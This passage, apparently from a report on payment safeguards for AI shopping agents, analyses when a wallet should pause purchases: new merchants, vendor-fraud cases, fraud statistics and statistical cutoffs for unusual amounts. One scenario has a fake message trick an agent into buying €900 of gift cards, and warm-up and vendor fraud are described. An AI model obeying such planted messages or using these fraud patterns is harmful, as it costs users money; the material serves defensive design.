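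Customers also vary in how many merchants they use. At the North American bank, a quarter of customers used 46 or fewer and another quarter used 87 or more, so under the same rule, some people would get about twice as many questions as others.

The number of different merchants people use also depends on the kind of shop. *The wisdom of the few* (Mariani, Gimenez and colleagues, 2020) uses data on more than 140 million first purchases at physical stores, from a major bank in an unnamed country in the Americas. Over about a year and a half, customers used an average of 7.5 eating places, 6.6 food stores and 3.4 clothing stores, with each average covering only people who bought from that kind of store. So a rule that covered only restaurants would have led to about twice as many questions per user as one that covered only clothing stores.

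Many of these questions would not prevent later ones, because the customer never returns to the merchant. Upside's *The Consumer Spend Report 2025* (2025) reports that 64% of new customers at fuel stations did not come back that year. The figure for online shops could be quite different, because fuel stations get a lot of passing traffic and Upside has a commercial interest in worrying retailers about retention.

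A baseline can also be incomplete because it covers only one of a user's cards. In *Customers and Retail Growth* (2021), Einav, Klenow and colleagues matched about half of the Visa credit cards in their US data to households. These households had 1.7 Visa cards on average, but 91% used only one of them at a given merchant in a given year. If Ilse always pays her pharmacy with one card and gives her agent the other, the pharmacy will look new even though she goes there every month. Importing the history of both cards would prevent that pause.

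### Ways to ask less often

The wallet could skip the pause when a merchant is new to the user but has traded for years and has good ratings. This would remove many pauses, but it would put honest newcomers at a further disadvantage. Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price* describes an eBay experiment with a vintage postcard dealer who had 2,000 positive comments and one negative. The dealer also sold under seven new names, and the established name sold more, at higher prices. The harm to small shops could be considerable, because a shop grows mainly by winning first-time buyers. Einav and colleagues attribute about 80% of the variation in merchants' sales to the number of customers, and the rest to how often and how much each one buys.

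Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) modelled a platform that earns commission on sales and found that the platform has an incentive to inflate its sellers' reputations. The model doesn't show how much real platforms do this, but wallet developers should be wary of relying on a rating from the company that profits from the sale.

A large wallet provider could instead check whether the merchant is new to all of its customers. If nine in ten of Ilse's new merchants already had many other buyers, her pauses would fall from five a month to one every two months. She would lose protection when her agent picks the wrong shop and that shop is popular. A fake shop that fooled many people's agents in its first week could also look established before the complaints arrived.

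Another option is a small allowance. Ilse might let her agent spend up to €15 at a new merchant without asking, with a limit of €30 a month across all new merchants. She could then lose at most €30 a month to shops she had never approved. If half of her one-off purchases cost less than €15, the pauses would fall to two or three a month. Purchases made with the allowance should stay out of the baseline, because otherwise a fake shop could sell her agent one €5 item and count as familiar from then on.

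European payment law lets customers keep a list of trusted payees with their bank. Banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. They may skip this check for payments to anyone on the list. The customer must pass the check to create or change the list. A wallet should copy this last requirement so that an agent cannot add a shop by itself.

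Fraud figures for these lists are mixed. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, publishes them as a share of the money paid:

| Payments to trusted payees without the check, 2024 | Fraud rate | Rate for all payments of that type |
|---|---:|---:|
| Online card payments | 0.02–0.03% | 0.033% (all card payments) |
| Bank transfers | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| Online e-money payments | 0.023% | 0.018% (all e-money payments) |

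The card figure is encouraging, but it was 0.19% in the second half of 2022, so it may not be stable. For transfers, a plausible explanation is that customers sometimes put a fraudster on the list themselves. Most transfer fraud in 2024 involved deceiving the payer, and a payer who believes the fraudster's story will pass any identity check.

If a list were the only rule, Ilse would have to answer more questions, because every purchase from an unlisted shop would cause a pause, not just the first. If her list covered 60% of her purchases, she would get ten pauses a month. It makes more sense to use the baseline for small orders and require the shop to be on the list for large ones.

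### How a seller can earn familiarity

A dishonest seller can exploit the merchant rule. Suppose a new shop sells Ilse a €6 cable, and her agent asks her to approve the purchase because the shop is new to her. She approves it, and the agent later buys an €8 phone case and a €9 charger there without asking. Everything arrives. In the third month the agent orders a €480 tablet from the same shop, again without asking, and it never comes.

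The preparation can cost the seller nothing, because honest sales make money. The seller can also prepare thousands of customers at once and then take all the large orders in the same week. Srivastava and Paul call this warm-up fraud and count it among the established patterns in card payments. Visa's risk guide also warns that properly vetted sellers sometimes turn to fraud later. According to the guide, customers can usually dispute a payment for up to 120 days. Ilse may well recover her €480, but she has to notice the problem and complain.

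The same trick works on public reputations. The economist Cabral describes eBay sellers "buying a reputation" by collecting good feedback as buyers before they sell much. A reader of Schneier's *Selling a Good Reputation on eBay* (2011) reported hundreds of e-books on sale for one cent, with an offer to exchange good feedback. So checking the seller's rating might not have stopped the tablet order.

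A better defence is to base a shop's familiarity on the size of past orders that went well. For example, the wallet could treat a shop as familiar only for orders up to three times the largest one that Ilse has received and kept for 30 days. After the €9 charger, the ceiling would be €27, so the tablet would cause a pause. The first expensive order from an honest shop where she had bought only small things would also cause one, but that seems a reasonable time to ask.

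A patient seller could still build up to a large purchase. After the €9 sale, it could sell Ilse items for €27, €81 and €243, and only then would a €480 purchase go through without a question. The seller would have to deliver those three items honestly over at least three months, and Ilse would have to want all of them.

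## How companies check new suppliers before paying them

When a wallet prompts Ilse about a new shop, it often shows little more than a name and an amount. Companies face the same decision with every new supplier but usually collect more evidence first. An accounts department keeps a vendor file, a list of approved suppliers with their tax numbers and bank accounts, and normally pays only the suppliers on it.

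Fraudsters get around this list in two main ways. In fictitious-vendor fraud, someone adds a supplier that does not exist and bills the company for goods or services nobody provided. In changed-details fraud, a fraudster persuades the company to replace a real supplier's bank account number, so money the company owes the supplier goes to the wrong account.

### Invented suppliers at Amazon

An operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia could approve both new suppliers and their invoices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*, she gave her subordinates the details of fake suppliers to enter in Amazon's system. The subordinates did not know the suppliers were fake. She approved the new entries, and she and her accomplices then submitted more than $10 million in invoices, which she also approved. Amazon paid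 about $9.4 million.

Two colleagues, one in loss prevention and one in human resources, supplied names and Social Security numbers for more fake suppliers. Some names belonged to relatives and associates, and others came from a seller of stolen personal data.

### Changed bank details at Google and Facebook

Between 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook sent more than $120 million to accounts controlled by a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas. Both companies bought large numbers of servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. Roberts (2017) identified the manufacturer as Quanta Computer in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*.

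The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* says that Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff then told employees of the two companies to send what they owed to those accounts, and the employees did. Google sent about $23 million in 2013 and Facebook sent about $98 million in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019).

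Rimasauskas quickly had the money moved to accounts in several other places, including Hungary and Hong Kong. The banks received forged invoices, contracts and letters meant to explain such large transfers. Google said it recovered its money, and Facebook said it recovered most of its losses.

The companies did owe the manufacturer for legitimate goods and services. Both already did regular business with a supplier of that name, and only the bank account was new, so a merchant rule that compared names would not have flagged the payments.

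### What each control stops

Requests to add a new supplier to the vendor file should come from someone who needs the goods and has no power to pay for them. This stops an accounts clerk from adding a fake supplier without help. At Amazon, the same manager requested the supplier and later approved the invoices. The rule doesn't cover changes to the bank details of a supplier already on file.

Staff then check that the supplier exists. They compare its name with its tax number and look for it in a company register, which normally gives an address and a registration date. A made-up company fails these checks, but a fraudster can register a real company or use a real person's identity. The Social Security numbers at Amazon belonged to real people, so they might well have passed. The Latvian company also existed and had the right name. Its registration date and country would have shown that it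 wasn't the real Quanta, which was founded in Taiwan in 1988.

Companies next check whether the bank account belongs to the named supplier. This catches a fraudster who puts a supplier's name on an invoice but gives a personal account number. It would probably not have caught Rimasauskas, who had opened his accounts in the name of the Latvian company.

A phone call is the best defence against changed bank details, as long as the number comes from the contract or earlier records rather than the email requesting the change. Someone at Quanta's real office could have told Google that the company had not moved its account to Latvia. A call is much less useful against an invented supplier, because whoever invented it also chose the phone number.

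Separation of duties means that different people add the supplier, approve the invoice and release the payment, so that one dishonest employee cannot do all three. Amazon's process involved more than one person, but the subordinates who entered the suppliers had only the information their manager gave them. Accomplices can also defeat this control. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 49% of cases involved two or more people acting together. The control doesn't help much either when an outsider has deceived everyone involved.

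The three-way match comes last, when the invoice arrives. Staff compare the order, the record of what was delivered, and the invoice. If the company ordered 100 chairs, received 90 and was billed for 100, staff hold the payment. An invoice for goods nobody ordered should fail as well, unless an insider has forged the other two records. Services are harder to check because nothing arrives at the warehouse, and the only proof of delivery may be a manager's word. The match doesn't catch changed bank details, because it only checks whether the company owes the money.

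### How common these frauds are, and what they cost

The ACFE study covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Its two most relevant categories are:

| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Billing schemes | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Check and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |
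| All cases | 100% | $104,000 | 12 months |

Both categories are broader than the frauds described here. Besides invented suppliers, billing schemes include inflated invoices and personal purchases charged to the employer. Payment tampering includes forged cheques as well as cases where an employee redirects a supplier's payment.

Billing schemes appeared in 28% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and in 18% at larger ones. One likely reason is that smaller organisations have fewer controls. Only 41% of them had managers regularly review accounts and transactions, compared with 79% of the larger ones.

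The best-known figures on fraud by outsiders cover business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. In 2024 they filed 21,442 and lost $2.77 billion. The victims include households. In August 2025, for example, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The receiving bank still had all of the money when the FBI asked for a freeze.

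ACFE asked each examiner for the largest fraud case they had completed, and only if they were reasonably sure who did it, so its figures leave out small, unsolved and undiscovered frauds. The typical loss is therefore probably lower than the table suggests. The FBI can count only what victims report, and many companies prefer not to report. Roberts searched the public records of Google and Facebook and found that neither had disclosed its loss.

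Neither source counts the honest suppliers that companies checked and paid, so the figures cannot give a base rate, or the recall or false alarm rate of any control. ACFE reports a median loss of $70,000 at organisations that monitored their data for fraud and $150,000 at those that did not. This is only weak evidence that monitoring works, because organisations that monitor probably have other good controls too.

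### The 2026 rules for US bank transfers

American companies pay many of their suppliers through the ACH network, which carries transfers between US bank accounts. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, introduced new fraud-monitoring requirements in 2026. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, they took effect in March for all banks that send payments and for the largest businesses and receiving banks, and in June for all other businesses and receiving banks.

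Each of them needs procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that are unauthorised or that someone obtained under "false pretenses". This term covers lying about who you are, whom you represent or who owns the account, so it includes changed-details fraud. It excludes scams involving fake, non-existent or poor-quality goods. It would not cover a shop that took Ilse's money and sent nothing, unless perhaps the shop had posed as a different one.

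The requirements do not oblige anyone to screen every payment, or to check any payment before processing it, and they do not change who bears the loss. Nacha mentions controls on changes to suppliers' payment details only as an example of what a business could do, but Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* (2026) tells business customers that they must validate payment instructions and have strong procedures for account changes. The FBI's figures group ACH payments with wire transfers, which follow separate rules, so they do not show how much email compromise the new requirements could cover.

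The most useful change may be that receiving banks now have to look for fraud too, which Nacha describes as a first. Unlike the payer, a receiving bank can see that an account is new, has been dormant, or has suddenly received far more than usual.

This evidence helped expose a fraud described by the FBI. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to an account that fraudsters were using to collect stolen money. The account's owner was another scam victim, who had been told to forward money to Hong Kong. The receiving bank had frozen the account a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it, so the bank asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money.

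### What a wallet could check

When the agent pauses at a new merchant, Ilse becomes the second person in a separation of duties. But if the agent supplies the shop's name and the reason for the purchase, she is in much the same position as the Amazon subordinates. She can check the cart against what she asked for, but she can't tell whether the shop is real without investigating it herself.

The wallet could do some of that work before it asks her:

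| Check | Likely cost | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register and VAT number | Often free | A shop with no company behind it | A shell company, or a number copied from a real firm |
| Age of the web address | Free or nearly free | A shop that opened last week | An old address that a fraudster has bought |
| Name on the bank account | Free to the payer in the euro area | An account in a stranger's name | Card payments, where the wallet does not see the account |
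| Complaints from other customers | Collecting and reviewing them | A shop that has already cheated someone | A shop with no victims yet |
| Phone call by staff | Several euros | An imitation of a real shop | A fake shop that answers its own phone |

Companies have better free ways to check a supplier than they used to. Anyone can search the UK company register and the EU's VAT-number service for free. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer a free check of whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer.

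Suppose the automatic checks cost the wallet €0.20 per shop, and a phone call takes ten minutes of staff time and costs €5. If Ilse buys from five new shops a month, checking them would cost the wallet €1 with automatic checks or €25 with calls. A company can justify a call because it may pay the same supplier for years, but €5 is a lot to spend checking a €38 order from a shop Ilse may never use again.

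The wallet can reduce the cost by reusing each result for all its customers. If 1,000 of them buy from the same shop, a €5 call costs half a cent per customer. But the shops that most need checking are often obscure, with few customers to share the cost. The wallet would also have to repeat the checks from time to time, because a shop can change hands.

If a shop passes the checks, the wallet could skip the pause. Suppose all three of Ilse's bad purchases in a year are from fake shops, and the checks clear 80% of the honest new shops and one of the three fakes. Her 60 questions a year would fall to about 13, and precision would rise from 5% to about 15%. But one fake shop would get her money without a question. Some honest sellers would still fail the checks, such as a potter who trades under her own name and has no company or VAT number.

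A more cautious wallet would still prompt Ilse about every new shop but include what it found. Unlike "New merchant, €38", the message "This website is 19 days old, and we found no company with this name" gives her a reason to refuse. The wallet should collect these facts itself, from sources that neither the agent nor the shop controls. If it relied on the agent, a fake shop could put a real company's registration number on its page and the agent might repeat it.

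For bank transfers, the wallet should also store each familiar payee's account number. Suppose Ilse's builder has finished her kitchen, and her agent finds an emailed invoice in his name for €4,000, with a new account number. She knows the builder, he did the work, and €4,000 is the agreed price, so the merchant and category rules would not fire, and neither would a spending limit high enough to allow that price. A trigger for changed account numbers would catch this payment, and it would rarely interrupt her because most people seldom change banks. The question she gets should include advice to ring the builder on the number she already has.

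## Deciding when an amount is unusual for one person

A spending limit high enough to let Ilse's agent pay her builder €4,000 is far too high for water filters. An anomaly trigger avoids using one limit for everything by calculating a cutoff from the amounts a person has already paid. This is difficult because ordinary spending includes some amounts that look very unusual compared with the rest.

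### Most purchases are small and a few are very large

*2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) reports that US consumers made an average of 47 payments a month in 2025. They made 30 of these in person, and 17 of those 30 were for less than $25. But *2025 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster and Hitczenko, 2026) puts the average payment at $141. Rent, other bills and a few big purchases pull that average up.

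Statisticians call amounts like these heavy-tailed. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines an amount *X* as heavy-tailed if the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every *t* above zero, and as light-tailed otherwise. In practice, heavy-tailed values quite often fall more than a few standard deviations from the mean, which is rare for light-tailed values such as people's heights.

The usual model for spending is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting financial trouble using call data*, found that it described 190 million card transactions at a Taiwanese bank. Very large purchases can be more common than it predicts. Mizuno (2008), in *Power Law of Customers' Expenditures in Convenience Stores*, found that it fitted the cheapest 90% of shopping trips in 9,750 receipts from a Japanese chain,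 but the top 10% followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, so doubling the amount divides the number of trips above it by about 5.7. Spanish card payments don't follow either curve neatly. Zanin, Papo and colleagues (2016), in *The topology of card transaction money flows*, found a long tail in two years of data from the bank BBVA, with a jump at €600, the default maximum for a debit card withdrawal.

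These studies pool many customers, so mixing rich and poor people could explain some of the tail, but probably not all of it. The model in *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (2026) reproduced the observed payment sizes only when individuals' own spending behaviour varied a lot.

JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Coping with Costs* (2017), which followed nearly 250,000 bank customers, provides better evidence about individuals. It defined a payment as extraordinary if it was at least $400, more than 1% of annual income, and more than two standard deviations from that person's monthly average in the same category. In a year, 37% of families made at least one such payment for medical care, car repairs or tax, with a median of $1,520. An agent that paused every payment meeting this definition would interrupt more than a third of families at least once a year, mostly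 over bills they had to pay.

### Why the mean plus three standard deviations fails

A common rule pauses a purchase if it exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations. Suppose Ilse's brother Jonas also makes 25 purchases a month and has a baseline of 200, with the same median of €30. His amounts vary more than hers because his agent also books flights and buys furniture. They are lognormal, and their logarithms have a standard deviation σ of 1.2, which puts about two-thirds of his purchases between €9 and €100. Then

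mean = 30 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ €62

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1) ≈ €111

cutoff = mean + 3 × standard deviation ≈ €393

(The cutoff is calculated from the unrounded figures.) About 1.6% of Jonas's ordinary purchases exceed the cutoff, or nearly five a year. If the amounts followed a bell curve, only 0.13% would exceed it, or one purchase every two and a half years.

The result is much the same with real shopping data. *Linking Shopping Transaction Data into the Avon Longitudinal Study* reports a mean of £22.41 and a standard deviation of £27.70 for loyalty-card purchases in the UK, so a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean would be about £106. Just under 1.8% of the purchases were above £100. The largest, £749.96, was about 26 standard deviations above the mean, which would be practically impossible if amounts followed a bell curve.

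The rule also becomes less sensitive after a big purchase. If Jonas buys a €5,000 kitchen, the mean rises a little and the standard deviation more than triples, so his cutoff rises from €393 to about €1,180. Collecting more data may not solve this, because when spending follows a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the true standard deviation is infinite and the estimate never converges. *Pareto law of the expenditure of a person in convenience stores* (2007) compares spending at another Japanese chain with a power law whose exponent is 2, the top of that range.

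### Four other ways to set a cutoff

The simplest repair is to do the same calculation on logarithms. If ȳ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of past amounts, the rule pauses a purchase of *x* euros when

z = (ln x − ȳ) / s > 3

For Jonas the cutoff is 30 × e^(3 × 1.2), or about €1,098, and only 0.13% of his ordinary purchases exceed it. The drawback is lower recall. If his agent buys the wrong €600 camera, *z* is 2.5 and the purchase goes through. The same mistake would cause a pause for Ilse, because her baseline, with 12 purchases above €100 and 2 above €200, fits a σ of about 0.8, which would put her cutoff at about €331. This rule therefore gives the least protection to people whose spending varies most.

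A second approach replaces the mean and standard deviation with two medians, which a single kitchen hardly moves. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance between the past amounts and their own median *m*. The rule pauses when

x > m + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Jonas's MAD is about €20.50, so his cutoff is only €121. Of his ordinary purchases, 12% exceed it, which would cause three pauses a month. The MAD measures the spread of everyday purchases, which is a poor guide to the tail. It works much better on the logarithms of the amounts, where the cutoff is again €1,098 and the kitchen barely changes it.

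The third method uses an empirical quantile, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The wallet chooses a false alarm rate α, sorts the *n* past amounts from smallest to largest, and pauses any purchase above the one in position

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives this position, and the *n* + 1 is a correction for small samples. With 200 purchases and α at 1%, *r* is 199, the second-largest amount. If Jonas's two largest purchases were €660 and €490, the cutoff is €490.

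The last method fits a curve only to the large purchases. It takes a high threshold *u*, counts the *k* past purchases above it, and assumes a power law from there upwards. The exponent *a*, the estimated share of purchases above *x*, and the cutoff are

1/a = (1/k) × Σ ln(xᵢ / u), summing over the *k* purchases above *u*

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) × (x/u)^(−a)

cutoff = u × (k / (nα))^(1/a)

Jonas has 20 purchases above €140. If a power law fitted to them has an exponent of 1.76, his cutoff for a 1% false alarm rate is about €518. The data from Mizuno's stores support fitting the tail separately. A lognormal fitted to the cheaper trips would put the three-standard-deviation cutoff at about 3,900 yen and predict that 0.13% of trips exceed it, while the power law implies about twice as many.

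But 20 purchases are too few to estimate an exponent precisely. A typical error of about 22% in *a* could put Jonas's cutoff anywhere between €410 and €755.

### A guarantee that needs no curve

The strictest quantile rule pauses a purchase only if it is larger than every past one. Its false alarm rate has a limit that holds for any distribution, however heavy its tail. If the *n* past purchases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same amounts is equally likely, then

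P(next purchase exceeds the largest of *n* past ones) ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

To prove this, let *Aᵢ* be the event that purchase *i* is strictly larger than all the others, where the purchases are numbered from 1 to *n* + 1 and the new one is last. At most one of these events can happen, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1. The events all have the same probability because every order is equally likely. So (*n* + 1) × P(*Aₙ₊₁*) ≤ 1, which means P(*Aₙ₊₁*) ≤ 1/(*n* + 1).

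If no two purchases can tie for the largest, the probability is exactly 1/(n + 1). Ties can only lower it. For Jonas, who has 200 past purchases, it is at most 1/201, or about 0.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a more general version that covers every rank, including the second-largest amount in the previous rule.

The pauses also become rarer as the baseline grows. Starting with no past purchases, Jonas would expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 pauses, or about six, in his first 200 purchases, and fewer than one in the following year's 300. However, the cutoff never falls. After the €5,000 kitchen, his agent could spend €4,900 on anything without a pause, unless the wallet drops old purchases from the baseline or uses a lower rank.

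*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), which uses similar ranks to detect anomalies, points out that such guarantees are averages over the possible baselines. Some people happen to have bought nothing very large yet, so they would get more false alarms than average. With 200 independent purchases each, about one person in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 1%.

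The result also doesn't measure recall, which depends on how large the bad purchases are. Zanin and colleagues found that illicit card payments tended to be larger than legal ones, so the amount should help somewhat in detecting bad purchases. But the bank's software had marked those payments as illicit, and if it already treated large amounts as suspicious, it would have been more likely to miss small frauds.

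### Holidays, house moves and inflation

Purchase amounts are exchangeable whenever they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but they can also be exchangeable without being independent. If someone could tell Jonas's real list of purchases from a copy with the dates shuffled, the amounts are not exchangeable.

If Jonas's median purchase doubles to €60 in December, about 2.3% of his purchases that month will exceed €660, instead of the usual 0.5%. The wallet could compare his December purchases with those from last December, but his baseline covers only eight months.

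A house move is worse, because the large purchases come close together. If Jonas's purchase amounts were equally likely to come in any order, the chance that his next two would both set new records would be about 1 in 40,000. But someone furnishing a flat could easily buy a bed one day and a more expensive washing machine the next. The easiest remedy is for Jonas to tell the wallet that he is moving and set a temporary budget.

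Inflation has a smaller effect. *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025) reports that the average US payment rose 21% in a year, to $142 in October 2024. That average includes transfers to savings, so it overstates any change in shop prices. Even if all of Jonas's purchases became 21% more expensive, the share above €660 would rise only from 0.5% to about 0.8%. The wallet can correct for this by scaling old amounts with a price index.

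The order of purchases can matter in an ordinary month too. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) notes that a long gap since the last supermarket visit probably makes the next shop a large one. A rule could allow for that by comparing spending per week instead of per purchase. The agent may also change what Jonas buys, which would make his older purchases a poor guide. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe weighted versions of their methods for data that change over time, which could give recent purchases more influence.

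### When there are only a few past purchases

A rank rule needs at least 99 past purchases before it can flag anything while guaranteeing a 1% false alarm rate. For a 0.13% rate, it needs about 740. At 25 purchases a month, Jonas would reach 99 after four months and 740 after two and a half years. Many people buy less often. *Cities through the Prism of People’s Spending Behavior* reports 178 million card transactions by about 4.5 million BBVA customers in 2011, or roughly 40 each. At that pace, 740 purchases would take more than 18 years.

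Some software includes the new purchase when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. A large purchase then increases the standard deviation used to judge it, so its *z*-score can never exceed (N − 1)/√N, where *N* is the number of purchases including the new one. For ten purchases the limit is 2.85, so a rule that pauses purchases with a *z*-score above 3 would never pause one, even for a million euros.

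Leaving out the new purchase fixes this, but a standard deviation from a handful of amounts is still unreliable. The standard correction for logarithms pauses when

ln x > ȳ + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, a wider version of the bell curve for small samples. To keep the false alarm rate at 0.13%, *t* must be about 6.6 with five past purchases and 4.3 with nine. It approaches 3 only as the baseline becomes large. The rule therefore starts out very lenient, and a fixed limit is safer during the first weeks.

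The wallet could also borrow from similar users:

starting point = (n × ȳ + w × g) / (n + w)

Here *g* is the average logarithm in the group, and *w* is the number of personal purchases that would carry the same weight as the group's average. Suppose a student has made five purchases with a typical amount of €12, similar users typically spend €30, and *w* is 20. The formula estimates the student's typical amount at about €25. After 200 purchases, if their typical amount were still €12, the estimate would be €13. The wallet can blend the spread in a similar way.

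It isn't obvious which users count as similar. In Mizuno's stores, the average child spent 438 yen and the average adult 566, a fairly modest difference, while the average trip cost 400 yen in the morning and 750 yen around midnight. These figures come from only one convenience-store chain, but they suggest that the circumstances of a purchase may be a better guide than the buyer's age. Borrowing another user's cutoff also works badly for thrifty people. If the student's wallet used Jonas's cutoff of €1,098, it could let through an order 90 times the size of the student's usual purchase.

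### Judging amounts within a category or shop

It makes sense to compare each amount with others of the same kind, since €90 is strange for a pizza order but not for a grocery order. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates ranks separately in each group.

Comparing purchases within separate groups can cause far more pauses than comparing them all together. Ilse's 200 purchases fall into 25 categories, each with one largest purchase. By the same reasoning as for new merchants, her next purchase has about a 25 in 200 chance of being the largest yet in its category. A rule that pauses every such purchase would therefore pause about 12.5% of her purchases, or about three a month. A rule that pauses only purchases larger than all her previous ones would pause about 0.5%.

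Doing this for each shop would be even worse. The 40 shops she used only once would each contribute a record, and those alone would make 20%.

When a category has too few purchases to show what is usual, the wallet can group it with similar ones, such as restaurants with takeaways, until it has enough. The wallet can also set a minimum amount for pausing a purchase. JPMorgan Chase Institute's definition counts only payments of at least $400, so it would ignore a $30 coffee order from someone who usually spends $4. For a shopping agent, €50 might be a better minimum, since a wrong €200 order is worth asking the user about.

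### A €900 flight and a €900 gift-card order

Suppose Jonas asks his agent to book a flight to Japan, and the agent finds one for €900. The next day, a fake message tricks the agent into buying €900 of gift cards. Jonas has made nine travel bookings, with a median price of €300 and a log standard deviation of 0.6. He has also bought nine gift cards, with a median price of €30 and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

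| Rule | Jonas's cutoff | Ordinary purchases above it | Flight | Gift cards |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | €393 | 1.6% | Pauses | Pauses |
| *z*-score on logarithms | €1,098 | 0.13% | Goes through | Goes through |
| Median and MAD | €121 | 12% | Pauses | Pauses |
| Median and MAD on logarithms | €1,098 | 0.13% | Goes through | Goes through |
| Empirical quantile, α = 1% | €490 | 1% | Pauses | Pauses |
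| Fitted tail, α = 1% | €518 | 0.9% | Pauses | Pauses |
| Largest past purchase | €660 | 0.5% | Pauses | Pauses |
| Logarithms within the category, corrected for nine purchases | €4,500 for travel, €286 for gift cards | 0.13% | Goes through | Pauses |

The first seven rules use only the amount, so they treat the two orders alike. The category rule separates them, but only because Jonas has bought enough gift cards. If he had bought five instead of nine, with the same median and spread, the corrected cutoff would be about €1,130 and the gift card order would go through.

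The purchase also has to be in the right category. Jonas's bank would count gift cards from a supermarket as groceries. A €900 order would probably still stand out, because he has placed many smaller grocery orders. The same order might not stand out on a marketplace where he buys both socks and sofas.

The €4,500 cutoff for travel is uncomfortably high. It would let the agent book a €3,000 business-class seat by mistake, although that is more than four times the price of anything Jonas has ever bought. A fixed limit of €1,000 alongside the category rule would pause that booking and still allow the €900 flight. How low to set the limit also depends on how much a mistake would cost him. Neither rule would pause the €900 ticket if it were for the wrong week.

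## Sudden changes to the cart or the price

If Jonas had already agreed to the right dates, a wallet could detect that the flight was for the wrong week. A cart-change trigger compares the cart at payment with an earlier version, called the *reference cart*, and pauses the purchase if the two differ too much. The reference cart is the last version the user approved or, if the user has not approved any, the first full quote the merchant gave the agent.

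A trigger based on changes to the cart or price can't catch an order that was wrong from the start. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use phone apps on someone's behalf and sometimes need to ask for missing details. One agent had to book a round trip without knowing the travel dates. It left the app's pre-filled dates in place and never treated them as a choice. The dates stayed the same throughout, so comparing carts would not have revealed the problem.

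### What can change and how to measure it

Checkout protocols already produce carts that software can compare. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, the merchant returns the authoritative cart and amount, and the agent can request the latest version at any time. A sample cart in *AP2 Mandates*, part of a similar standard called UCP, lists each item's ID, unit price and quantity, and the totals. A wallet does not normally see the cart, so the agent software would have to send the wallet both the earlier and later versions. If the merchant signs them, the agent can't edit them unnoticed.

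| What changes | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Number added and number removed | A case appears in a phone order: 1 added |
| Quantity | New quantity minus old | One pack becomes ten: +9 |
| Seller | Changed, yes or no | A marketplace switches the order to another seller |
| Unit price | (new − old) / old | €22 becomes €25: +14% |
| Fees | Money added, as a share of the old total | €3 booking fee on €38: +8% |
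| Delivery address | Changed, yes or no | The parcel now goes to a stranger |
| One-off purchase or subscription | Changed, yes or no | A single bag of coffee becomes one a month |

The strictest rule pauses after any change at all. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) takes this approach with customer-service agents: a confirmation covers one unchanged action, and any change needs a new explanation and a new approval. This is safe, but Ilse would get a question whenever delivery went up by ten cents. A more practical rule pauses the purchase if any of these is true:

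- The seller or delivery address has changed, or a one-off purchase has become a subscription.
- The cart contains an extra item or a larger quantity, unless the item is an acceptable substitute for a missing one.
- The unit price of any item has risen by more than 10%.
- The total has risen by more than a set tolerance, or is above a ceiling the user stated.

Any one condition is enough to pause the purchase. If the wallet averaged the measures instead, a steady price could outweigh a changed address. The wallet also has to compare the carts line by line, because a check for a higher total would miss a shop replacing a €12 item with an €11 one.

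### A grocery order with a substitution

Suppose Ilse approves a grocery order, and the shop then runs out of her coffee and offers another brand.

| | Approved cart | Cart at payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ground coffee, usual brand | €6.00 | – |
| Ground coffee, another brand | – | €6.40 |
| 19 other items | €44.00 | €44.00 |
| Delivery | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| Total | €55.00 | €55.40 |

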